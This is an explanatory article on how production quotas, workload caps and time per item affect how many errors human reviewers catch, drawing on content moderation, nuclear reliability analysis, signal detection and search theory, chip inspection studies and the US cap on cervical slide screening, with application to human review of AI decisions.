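# How quotas, workload and time per item affect the quality of human review

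## What is review throughput, and what does it have to do with oversight?

Review throughput is the number of items one reviewer completes in a given time. The items may be slides, scans, documents, posts or the decisions of an AI system, and the reviewer tries to find the wrong ones before they do harm. Most reviewers have a production target, and whoever sets it also determines, often unintentionally, how long they can spend on each item.

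The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes the work of Álvaro, a pseudonymous TikTok moderator in Bogotá who had a target of 900 videos a day. He worked from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. with two hours of breaks, which left 28 seconds per video, about 15 of them for viewing. When he once finished only 700 videos, or 36 seconds each over the same hours, his employer, the outsourcing company Teleperformance, gave him a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance". Any such notice cancels the month's bonus, worth up to a quarter of his base pay. Neither TikTok nor Teleperformance answered the detailed allegations, but both said they were committed to their workers' wellbeing.

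Álvaro's 900 is a quota, the minimum number of items that the employer expects a reviewer to complete. A workload cap is the maximum number a reviewer may complete, such as the legal limit in the United States on how many cervical slides one person may screen in a day. A quota reduces the time available for each item, whereas a cap protects that time but doesn't ensure that reviewers use it, since they can still rush to finish early.

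Nominal time per item is shift length divided by items completed, which gives Álvaro's 28 seconds if his breaks don't count as part of the shift. Effective review time is the part of nominal time that the reviewer spends examining content that could reveal an error. For Álvaro, it was at most the 15 seconds of viewing. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators Tania Chatterjee interviewed in India routinely received around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift. That is about 19 seconds per item without pauses, so their effective review time must have been shorter.

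Time spent on the wrong part of an item does not count as effective time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. Lowering the quota also does not help if the interface never shows the overseer the cues that reveal a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether these cues are accessible to the overseer in time from whether the overseer can notice them.

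The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer stops. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who rejects every tenth item without reading it has a rate of 10% on both.

Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the item contained. A high approval rate does not prove it. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, a flawless reviewer approves 98% of its decisions, and someone who clicks "approve" on everything approves 100%. The two reviewers differ in how they respond to a wrong item. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes and is not just a symbolic gesture.

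### Human reliability analysis and reliability credit

Human reliability analysis is the engineering practice of estimating how often people fail at a task, for use in a risk calculation. Its best-developed form comes from nuclear power, where it supplies the human part of a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment and people can fail and with what consequences. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2005, asks analysts to identify the human failures that matter, model them and estimate the probability of each. In one NRC method, as described in the agency's step-by-step guide, the analyst first classifies the failure as one of diagnosis, action or both. The analyst then rates the conditions that affect performance, calculates a human error probability from those ratings, and adjusts it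 for dependence, meaning that one failure can make the next more likely. Time is also a direct factor, and another NRC report deals with the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than is available before harm follows.

Reliability credit is the amount by which an analysis lowers its estimate of risk because a person is there to act or, in review, to check the items. That credit depends on assumptions, and it is easy to be too generous about how much time people will have. An NRC information notice describes a plant whose safety analysis relied on operators to shut off nonessential cooling loads after an earthquake. To give them enough time, the plant's owner assumed that an intake canal not built to withstand earthquakes would stay available for at least an hour. The NRC reviewed the analysis in December 1995 and objected that the owner had taken credit for both the canal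 and the operators' actions. An organisation that lists "human review" among an AI system's safeguards makes the same kind of claim, and it too needs to show that the people have enough time. The analogy is imperfect because a reviewer has to keep up with an endless queue rather than respond to a single event.

### What the review removes

Suppose an AI system produces errors at rate e, and reviewers catch a share c of them. Errors then get through at the rate

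e(1 − c).

Without review, errors get through at rate e. Review that catches a fraction c of them lowers that rate by e × c. If c = 0, review changes nothing, however many reviewers there are and however carefully the procedure describes their duties. For example, 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2% contain 200 errors. A catch rate of 60% lets 80 of them through, and a catch rate of zero lets through all 200. How c depends on the seconds available for each item has to be measured, and the result determines whether there is a time floor, an effective review time below which a safety analysis should set c to zero.

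The formula treats all errors alike, so reviewers who catch the trivial ones and miss the dangerous ones can have a fairly high c and remove little risk. It also leaves out the harm of false rejections. Moreover, an organisation normally sees only the errors its reviewers catch, a point that *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes with the same formula in different notation. In the example above, reviewers report 120 errors and miss 80. If haste halves their catch rate to 30%, they report 60 and miss 140, and a manager reading the monthly count could easily conclude that the AI system had improved.

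### The capacity condition

Whether reviewers can work at the necessary depth is partly arithmetic. Naito states the condition as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. L is broader than effective review time. It covers working out what sort of statement the item makes, judging it, and responding, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection.

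If five reviewers each have six hours of real review time per day, C is 1,800 minutes. If the AI system sends them 1,200 decisions a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the load is 2,400 minutes. The ratio of capacity to load, which Naito calls the coverage ratio, is then 0.75. If the reviewers check 900 decisions properly and approve the other 300 without checking them, a catch rate of 80% on the checked decisions becomes 60% over the whole queue. At an error rate of 2%, about 10 wrong decisions a day get through, compared with about 5 if every decision were checked properly. If the reviewers instead spend 90 seconds on every decision, the result depends on how steeply the catch rate falls between 120 and 90 seconds, which can't be calculated from these figures.

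*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which reviewers had too little time per item. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check two sets of 41 student answers that an AI model had graded, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a proper check took one minute, they could have checked only 20 of the 82 answers.

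A quota hides overload because, as the work behind each batch of items grows, reviewers still complete the required number on time but review them less thoroughly. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025) reports that Michael Nkoko, a former moderator at a contract firm for Meta, said mistaken removals by AI had produced more appeals for people to handle while his daily quota stayed in force. Meta replied that mistakes make up a small portion of the content it removes. A more accurate AI system does not reduce the review load in simple proportion to its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%, so the first required about a third more reviewer effort.

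Naito describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and this caution is warranted because L is hard to pin down. V is easy to count and C can come from a staff roster, but L has to be measured, and it varies greatly within one queue. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes much less work than one with fifty claims and eighty references. Naito would therefore cap examiners' combined hours, say at 100 a week, and let the number of completed items fall when items take longer. Unlike a workload cap, this limit needs no estimate of the average item, but it leaves a backlog that somebody has to answer for. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that when many AI agents interact, oversight may saturate before people can intervene.

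### Sensitivity and threshold

When time runs short, a reviewer may become less able to tell wrong items from correct ones. Alternatively the reviewer may tell them apart as well as before, but lean towards whichever answer is easier to give, which is usually approval. Both changes can lower the catch rate, and they call for different remedies. Signal detection theory, a branch of the psychology of perception and judgment, provides a way to separate them. It starts from the four things that can happen to an item:

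| | The item is wrong | The item is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer stops or corrects it** | Catch | False rejection |
| **Reviewer approves it** | Miss | Correct approval |

The theory supposes that each item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups. The response threshold is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer stops an item. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

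sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A threshold above zero means the reviewer leans towards approval.

A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10% has a sensitivity of 2.1 and a threshold of 0.2. Under a tighter quota, the catch rate drops to 60%. The false rejection rate falls to about 3% if only the threshold has moved, but rises to about 24% if only sensitivity has dropped, so reviewers' decisions on correct items are needed to tell the two cases apart. Overall accuracy is misleading here. With 2% of items wrong, the reviewer who only became more lenient goes from about 90% accurate to about 96%, while missing twice as many errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally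 that evaluations of AI assistance based on accuracy and agreement cannot show whether the design has shifted people's evidence threshold.

The best threshold for rejecting an item depends on how rare errors are and on the consequences of each outcome. At an error rate of 2%, there are 49 correct items for every wrong one, so a reviewer should lean towards approval unless missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct item. A quota gives the reviewer a further reason to prefer whichever answer is faster. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written reason, every rejection uses up seconds that the reviewer needs for the next item, and the threshold that suits the reviewer differs from the one that suits the public. The easier answer is not always approval. Chatterjee found that on platforms where removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four,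 moderators were more likely to remove problematic content altogether.

Experiments have found that time pressure can both reduce reviewers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell the cases apart, and shift their threshold for choosing one answer over the other. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, had 80 students compare pairs of face photographs, as a passport officer would, with a target time of 2 to 10 seconds per pair. Only 15 of the 200 pairs showed different people. Sensitivity was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10, and at 2 seconds the students recognised 58% of the mismatches. They leaned towards answering "same person" at every target except 10 seconds, but their threshold did not differ reliably between targets, so the evidence for a shift is weaker than the evidence for lost sensitivity.

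Studies have found mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on an automated aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants under high time pressure searched less of each X-ray image before declaring a bag clear, and their sensitivity fell, but they did not rely more on the aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, 28 participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. The increase was modest and the sample small, and relying more on advice does harm only when the advice is wrong.

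The usual sensitivity formula can give a different result when a reviewer's threshold changes, even if their ability does not. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports what happened when professional screeners were told to stop bags more readily. Only their threshold changed, yet sensitivity calculated with the formula above fell, while a measure that allows for unequal spread in the two groups did not change. This implies that a reviewer who drifts towards approval will look more sensitive, which can hide a real loss of ability.

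## How does the chance of catching an error depend on the time spent?

As a reviewer spends more time on an item, the chance of catching an error rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off until doubling the time adds almost nothing. The start is slow because reviewers usually spend the first seconds finding out what the item is. Experimental psychologists found this pattern in simple laboratory tasks, and wartime researchers who studied how to search for submarines derived most of it from probability theory.

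### The speed–accuracy function

A speed–accuracy function is a curve that plots how accurate people are against how long they take. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the idea to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. In 1977 Wayne Wickelgren argued that psychologists should measure the whole curve, because a single average for speed and accuracy mixes up how able people are with how cautious they choose to be. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* describes the three parts he expected: a delay in which performance stays at chance, a steep rise, and a ceiling. The usual equation, in the form that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives, is

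d′(t) = λ × (1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 otherwise.

Here d′ is sensitivity and t is time.

The intercept, δ, is the moment when the reviewer first has any information that separates wrong items from correct ones. For someone who checks benefit decisions, this moment might come after opening the file and reading what the applicant asked for. A reviewer who decides sooner may still stop some items, but is as likely to stop a correct item as a wrong one.

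The rate, β, describes how fast sensitivity rises after the intercept. Performance reaches about 63% of its ceiling a time 1/β later (*Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*). Two reviewers who do equally well with plenty of time can perform quite differently under a quota if their rates differ. In an experiment Heitz reports, people with high and low working memory identified a letter among distracting letters, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the hard trials, both groups started at chance and appeared to reach the same ceiling, but accuracy rose faster in the high-memory group.

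The ceiling, λ, is the reviewer's chance of catching an error with unlimited time. If it is low, more time won't help much, and the organisation has to improve the training, the information on the screen or the definition of an error.

These experiments concern single judgments that take less than a second, whereas a reviewer may need to make dozens of judgments per item. The general relationship between time and accuracy is probably similar in review, but the specific numbers do not apply.

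Alternatively, hurried people may be less accurate on average because they guess on some items and judge the rest as carefully as ever. In a simple colour task described by Heitz, the data fitted this explanation well. In a harder task comparing rectangles, accuracy still varied with time after the researcher excluded the likely guesses, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. Still, an average of 30 seconds per item may come from a reviewer who skips half the queue and spends a minute on each of the others.

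### Search as a series of random glances

Much review is a search for something that may not be there, such as a shadow on a scan or a false sentence in a summary. *Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) derives the chance of finding the target from how the searcher's eyes move. Morse had headed the US Navy group that developed the theory during the Second World War.

Eyes do not sweep smoothly over a scene. They stop for a quarter to half a second, take in fine detail from a few degrees around the line of sight, and jump elsewhere. Suppose each stop has the same small chance g of revealing the target. The chance that the target remains undiscovered after n stops is (1 − g)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−ng) when g is small. Because the stops come at a steady rate, the chance of having found the target by time t is

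P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ),

where τ, the time constant, is the average time needed to find it. The searcher has a 63% chance of success by time τ, 86% by 2τ and 95% by 3τ.

The derivation requires the glances to be independent, and Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treated them as essentially independent trials. This amounts to assuming that the searcher doesn't remember where they have looked. After a minute of searching without success, they are no closer to finding the target than at the start, because the next glance may land on a spot they have already examined.

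Morse gives the example of a person looking for one book in a large, unordered bookcase, who in practice scans 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a case of 300 books has a time constant of two minutes, so a random search finds the book within two minutes 63% of the time. An orderly scan at the same pace, without overlaps or lapses, would find it every time. Real searches usually fall between the two.

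Industrial engineers applied the model to factory inspection. In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), Colin Drury described seven inspection studies and found similar relations between speed and accuracy whatever the product. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* uses the formula to calculate the pace at which the cost of inspectors' time balances the cost of their errors. Its companion paper, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, notes that standard work-measurement techniques are poorly suited to choosing such a pace. Quotas present the same difficulty, because timing inspectors shows how long they take over an item but not what they would have found with more time.

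Military researchers added a ceiling and a delay to the formula. Friedman, Mark and Skirlo (2019), in *What probability distribution describes search?*, note that soldiers often fail to find a target in a cluttered scene even with unlimited time. Clutter and distance both lower the ceiling and lengthen the time constant. Their delay is the half-second to a second an observer needs to click on the target. The search formula then has the same form as Wickelgren's, but it gives a probability of detection instead of a sensitivity.

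### Where the search model fails

Reviewers rarely look at random. Conspicuous features draw their eyes, and they know from experience where errors tend to be, so they can find more errors in the first seconds than the formula implies. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, which concerns Navy workstation displays, reports that earlier models assumed that nothing guides the search in these ways and that a person who looks directly at a target always detects it.

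Reviewers can catch some errors with hardly any search. Experts can sometimes tell that an image is abnormal before examining its parts, and *Information-Limited Parallel Processing in Difficult Heterogeneous Covert Visual Search* found that people judge several elements at once in a single glance, even in many difficult displays. Reviewers cannot catch other errors however long they look, such as a fact missing from an AI summary when the source document is not on the screen.

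A real queue mixes all of these, and reviewers also differ. In one experiment that Friedman and colleagues cite, 42 observers searched 69 simulated images from each of two generations of sensor, and the fastest observers found targets at a rate 75% to 85% above the average. Combining fast and slow searches gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then keeps rising slowly. A curve with a single time constant, fitted to the early part, will overestimate what longer reviews catch.

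### Inspection at an imposed pace

*Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973) tested nine IBM inspectors, each with at least six months' experience. The inspectors examined integrated-circuit chips through a microscope and accepted or rejected each one. Of the 990 chips, 18% had defects, which ranged from obvious to subtle. Each inspector worked at her normal pace of a few seconds per chip, at twice that pace, and at three slower ones, while a moving pointer showed whether she was ahead or behind. The researchers rotated chip types across the paces so that no pace got only the easy chips.

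| Time per chip, relative to normal | All defects missed | Too little clearance at the chip's edge: missed | Touching or narrowed features: missed | Good chips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 5.0% | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 6.4% | 56.0% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 16.5% | 3.4% | 46.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 2.9% | 46.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 4.6% | 42.6% | 2.6% |

Giving inspectors 50% more time cut misses by more than a quarter. Adding more time than that brought no further improvement, and the inspectors complained of boredom. Across a sixfold range of times, the overall miss rate varied by less than a factor of two, but the effect differed greatly between types of defect. Inspectors caught edge defects about equally well at every pace, probably because they noticed them in peripheral vision. For touching or narrowed features, halving the time raised the miss rate from 56% to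 86%, and tripling the original time lowered it only to 43%. A manager who tested a faster pace only on obvious errors would wrongly conclude that it did no harm.

The formulas for sensitivity and threshold suggest that both changed with inspection time. Between the shortest and longest times, sensitivity rises from about 2.6 to 2.9 and the threshold falls from about 0.8 to 0.5. The hurried inspectors were therefore somewhat worse at telling faulty chips from good ones, and also more inclined to accept a chip.

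The experiment is also evidence against purely random search. When an inspector saw the same chips again at the same pace, she classified 97% of them as she had before. She would have matched her earlier classifications about 90% of the time if every defect had been equally easy to miss and each look had been independent of the last. Much of the ceiling therefore came from particular chips that the inspectors kept getting wrong. Whether some of these chips were defective depended on how a defect was defined. When the 27 chips that the researchers had marked in advance as borderline were excluded, the miss rate at the normal pace fell from 23.2% to 16.5%.

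Schoonard and colleagues did not establish how short an inspection would have to be to become useless, because inspectors still caught 70% of the defects in half their normal time.

### An invented curve

A worked example shows what an intercept does to a quota. The following curve is invented and describes no real group of reviewers. For an effective review time of t seconds, the catch rate is

c(t) = 0.9 × (1 − exp(−(t − 20)/40)) for t above 20, and zero below.

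The reviewer needs 20 seconds to take in the case. The time constant is 40 seconds, and one error in ten would escape however long the review lasted. Setting c, the chance of catching an error, to zero for the first 20 seconds adds to Wickelgren's function the assumption that a reviewer who doesn't know anything about the case yet would approve it.

| Effective review time | Catch rate |
|---|---|
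| 20 s | 0 |
| 23.4 s | 0.07 |
| 30 s | 0.20 |
| 60 s | 0.57 |
| 90 s | 0.74 |
| 120 s | 0.83 |
| 240 s | 0.90 |

Increasing the time per item from 30 to 60 seconds raises the catch rate by 37 percentage points, while increasing it from 120 to 240 seconds adds only 7. The curve also shows how much time a chosen catch rate requires, which is one way to set a minimum time per item.

A quota of 1,000 items in 6.5 working hours would leave 23.4 seconds per item. Even if the reviewer spent all of that time on the content, the catch rate would be about 7%. If pages took four seconds to load, the remaining 19.4 seconds would not exceed the intercept, and the catch rate would be zero.

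At this pace it would be better to read fewer items. With an error rate of 2%, the 1,000 items contain 20 errors. A reviewer who spends 23.4 seconds on each item catches one or two of them, while one who picks 390 items at random, spends a minute on each and approves the other 610 unread catches between four and five. Reading fewer items stops being better when there is more time per item. The five reviewers in the earlier example have 1,800 minutes for 1,200 decisions. They could catch 74% of the errors by spending 90 seconds on each decision, but spending two minutes on each of 900 decisions would catch only 62% of the errors in the whole queue. On this curve, reading fewer items is better when there are less than about 54 seconds available per item, which is where the number of errors caught per second of review is highest. Without an intercept or some other slow start, the curve would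 get less steep from the beginning, and spreading the time evenly over similar items would always be at least as good.

### Why observed times mislead

Comparing catch rates for short and long reviews in an organisation's own logs can give a misleading estimate of the effect of time, because reviewers may spend longer on errors that are harder to catch. Suppose reviewers spend 30 seconds on each obvious error and catch 90% of them, and spend 90 seconds on each subtle one and catch 50%. Slower reviews would appear worse, although more time might have improved both catch rates.

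Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, separate the effects of difficulty and hurry. A harder item gives a person poorer information, whereas an instruction to hurry lowers the amount of information the person requires before deciding. Recorded time reflects both. Heitz shows how this can mislead, using simulated data in which accuracy rises from 50% to 90% as the deadline lengthens from 225 to 425 milliseconds. If wrong answers take slightly longer than right ones, slower answers are less accurate within each deadline, even though allowing more time raises accuracy. *Fast and slow errors* describes a simple model in which hurrying people lowers their accuracy, although their quick and slow answers are equally accurate under any one instruction.

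Differences between people also distort the apparent effect of time on accuracy. In another of Schoonard and colleagues' experiments, inspectors chose their own pace. The two most accurate of five took 2.6 seconds per chip on average, and the two least accurate took 4.0. The better inspectors were probably more skilled, and the comparison is no evidence that hurrying the others would have helped them. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) reported that Thackray found no relationship between speed and accuracy in simulated aircraft inspections. If those inspectors also set their own pace, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a quota.

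Logs can also be misleading in the other direction, because a reviewer who finds an error has to write it up, which makes the review take longer. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* makes a related point about laboratory data: accuracy depends on processing time, which is not the same as response time.

Isolating the effect of time requires someone other than the reviewer to set it, for reasons unrelated to the items. Experimenters can assign time limits at random, and a few have made radiologists read at double speed. A new law or work rule can also provide a natural experiment if it changes the time allowed while the items stay much the same. The limit should resemble the one reviewers face in practice, because people search differently when their time is limited. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005) reports that the average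 time to detect a target is shorter under a time limit than without one. Part of that difference arises because a limit cuts off the slowest finds, but whatever the cause, a time constant measured in unhurried searches cannot be used unadjusted to calculate the effect of a quota.

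## What happened when the law capped how many cervical slides one person may screen?

For a Pap smear, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. Here the slide is the item, and the catch rate is the share of abnormal slides that the screener flags. Since the early 1990s, US regulations have capped the number of slides one screener may examine in a day. A good test of how time affects accuracy requires that someone other than the screener set the time per item, and the cap does this for the minimum time. But the regulators had little data on how the cap would affect the catch rate.

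### The 100-slide cap

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* published Walt Bogdanich's investigation of laboratories whose errors had left cervical cancers undetected. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes a headline about "cut-rate Pap mills" and screeners with an "incentive to rush". *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) reports that screeners in some of the laboratories examined about 200 or more slides a day by hand. That left at most 2.4 minutes per slide in an eight-hour day. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that before 1988 some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Low prices probably added to the pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reports that some laboratories charged as little as $1 per smear to attract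 doctors' other business.

Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The current rule, 42 CFR 493.1274(d), allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in any 24 hours, including slides for other laboratories. Screening 100 slides must take at least eight hours, which works out to 4.8 minutes each. The limit shrinks in proportion for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that a laboratory with a single slide a year could in theory break the rule by screening it in four minutes.

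The 100 slides are a maximum. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must set an individual limit for every screener and reassess it at least every six months. The limit is based on a recheck of 10% of the cases the screener called negative and on how far the supervisor agrees with the screener's abnormal findings. The rule also forbids laboratories to use the 100 as a performance target.

In practice, laboratories applied the law more loosely. Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit. He had never inspected a laboratory that had noticed its own violations, because supervisors checked the total against 100 slides but seldom worked out the limit for people who had screened for less than eight hours. Moriarty saw some danger of laboratories treating the limit as "something to shoot for". She had heard rumours of owners who told screeners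 to finish the maximum before going home, though she knew of nobody who worked that way.

Nobody seems to defend the legal cap as a scientific result. Birdsong told a federal advisory committee that some limit was clearly necessary but that there had been no robust data to base it on. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes the cap to expert consensus. Moriarty would base the limit on the catch rate instead. If a laboratory wants to catch 95% of abnormal slides and its screeners can do so only at 40 slides a day, she argued, the limit should be 40.

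Moriarty credits workload limits with much of the improvement in cervical screening since 1988. She may be right, but the federal rules also require laboratories to recheck a tenth of negative cases and to re-examine a patient's old slides when they find a serious abnormality. Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, and new ways of preparing samples arrived later. The cap doubled the minimum time per slide in laboratories where screeners had been reading 200 a day each, but it is not known how much of the improvement came from that extra time.

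### How imaging devices changed the count

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine. A screener who sees nothing abnormal in those fields may pass the slide. Otherwise the screener must examine the whole slide, which is called full manual review. In 2008 the FDA approved a second device, the FocalPoint GS, which selects 10 fields. The FDA set the daily limit at 200 slides for the ThinPrep system and 170 for the FocalPoint GS.

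Both limits came from trials in which few people screened for a full day. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, a presentation by Elsheikh, chair of an American Society of Cytopathology task force on workload, gives the details. In the ThinPrep trial, six of the eight screeners averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours a day. The manufacturer scaled their output up to eight hours, so the fastest screener's figure of 230 slides a day came from about 120 slides in 4.2 hours. In the FocalPoint trial, no screener for whom the manufacturer reported data averaged more than five hours a day.

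Scaling up assumes that people can keep the same pace and accuracy all day without breaks. In the ThinPrep trial, the laboratory whose screeners came closest to a full day, at 7.8 hours, had the lowest average output, 109 slides. Laboratories differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that longer days slowed people down, but it gives little support to a limit of 200. Gutierrez notes that the trials did not record the time spent on each slide, and Birdsong found nothing in either device's package insert about how sensitivity changes with workload.

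Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that a screener had examined first by selected fields and then in full. In July 2010 the FDA published a single method, which converts every slide into a share of the original 100:

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide, by hand | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
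| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

If a share f of the slides goes on to full review, a screener may examine N slides a day, where

N × (0.5 + f) ≤ 100.

The limit is 200 slides if none need full review, 142 if one in five does, and 100 if half do. Unlike a plain count, this method treats harder slides as more work. However, a laboratory can get more slides from each screener by sending fewer for full review, so safety depends on screeners' willingness to send slides for full review. Bredt reported the opposite complaint from some people, who thought that counting a fully reviewed slide as 1.5 slides was too high because a screener who has seen the selected fields already has an impression of the slide.

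### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) reported the most detailed test of these workloads in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*. For eight weeks, they followed three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory, who had 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience. Together the three screened 9,667 slides with the ThinPrep system. They worked at their usual speed for the first three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked each screener to aim for about 15% more than in the second phase, and stressed that this was an expectation and not a quota. Other screeners at the laboratory rechecked every slide.

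| | Usual pace | Last phase | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | .31 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | not given |
| Slides given full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% | < .001 |
| All abnormal findings | 10.4% | 8.3% | < .001 |
| Atypical cells of uncertain significance | 6.7% | 4.9% | < .001 |
| Low-grade lesions | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| High-grade lesions | 0.9% | 0.7% | .37 |
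| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% | .08 |

The false-negative fraction is the share of abnormal slides that a screener missed and a colleague found on rechecking. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if pace had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that probability is below .05. By that standard, the fall in abnormal findings is significant, but the near-doubling of misses is not.

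Elsheikh and colleagues observed 11 missed slides in the first phase and 21 in the last. They also give a P value below .01 for the misses, which they obtained by tripling these counts because rechecking finds only about 30% of such errors. Tripling may give a fair estimate of the true number of misses, but it adds no observations, so the smaller P value shouldn't persuade anyone.

The paper's figures for the last phase are also inconsistent. Its counts for the three individual screeners add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%. The combined table gives 300 and a rate of 8.3%, but 300 out of 3,107 is 9.7%. The fall in abnormal findings and the rise in the false-negative fraction are significant only with the count of 267, for which the usual test gives P values of about .02 and .04. With 300, the P values are about .33 and .08.

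The three screeners responded differently. The fastest screener's rate of abnormal findings changed the most, falling from 11.7% to 8.5%. Another screener increased her daily output by 37%, the most of the three, but her rate fell only slightly, from 10.4% to 9.8%. She had also cut back least on full manual reviews. Elsheikh and colleagues take this as a sign that skipping those reviews caused much of the decline in abnormal findings, which is plausible but hard to establish from three people.

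The low-grade category held steady while the uncertain category shrank. Earlier studies had found low-grade lesions easier to recognise than high-grade ones, so this resembles the result for the IBM chip inspectors, who kept catching the conspicuous defects at double speed. The screeners also seem to have begun reserving the uncertain label for stronger cases, since the share of slides with that label that tested positive for high-risk HPV rose from 47.6% to 58.6%.

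The screeners' later accounts fit this reading. They had stopped looking just outside the selected fields, treated mildly altered cells as normal and no longer showed difficult slides to colleagues, because it took too long. Two of them used a timer. Nobody had given them a quota, but they had set themselves one and kept to it. They sometimes couldn't tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. All three said they could have kept up the first phase's pace indefinitely, but not the pace of the later phases. They felt guilty because they had come to see getting through slides as their main task and had thought less about patients.

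A second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the FocalPoint system and the same three-phase design, again with three screeners. According to Elsheikh's task-force presentation, daily output rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides while time on the selected fields fell from 5.5 to 3.7 minutes per slide. The share of slides given full review halved, from 38% to 19%, and abnormal findings dropped from 15.5% to 10.5%. The presentation also gives false-negative fractions of 1% and 6.9% and describes the change as a 60% increase, but a rise from 1% to 6.9% is nearly sevenfold. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the study supports a rise in misses but doesn't reliably show how large it was.

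Together the two studies cover six people. Neither had a comparison group that kept to its usual pace over the same weeks, so practice, tiredness or a change in the mix of patients could account for part of the difference. The P values were calculated as if every slide were an independent observation, which makes the evidence from six screeners look stronger than it is. The screeners in the first study also knew that colleagues would recheck all their work, which may have made them less careful. The replication was not fully independent, because Elsheikh co-authored it. Elsheikh (2015) later described all the changes in both studies as statistically significant, but the P value of .08 in his own paper contradicts this.

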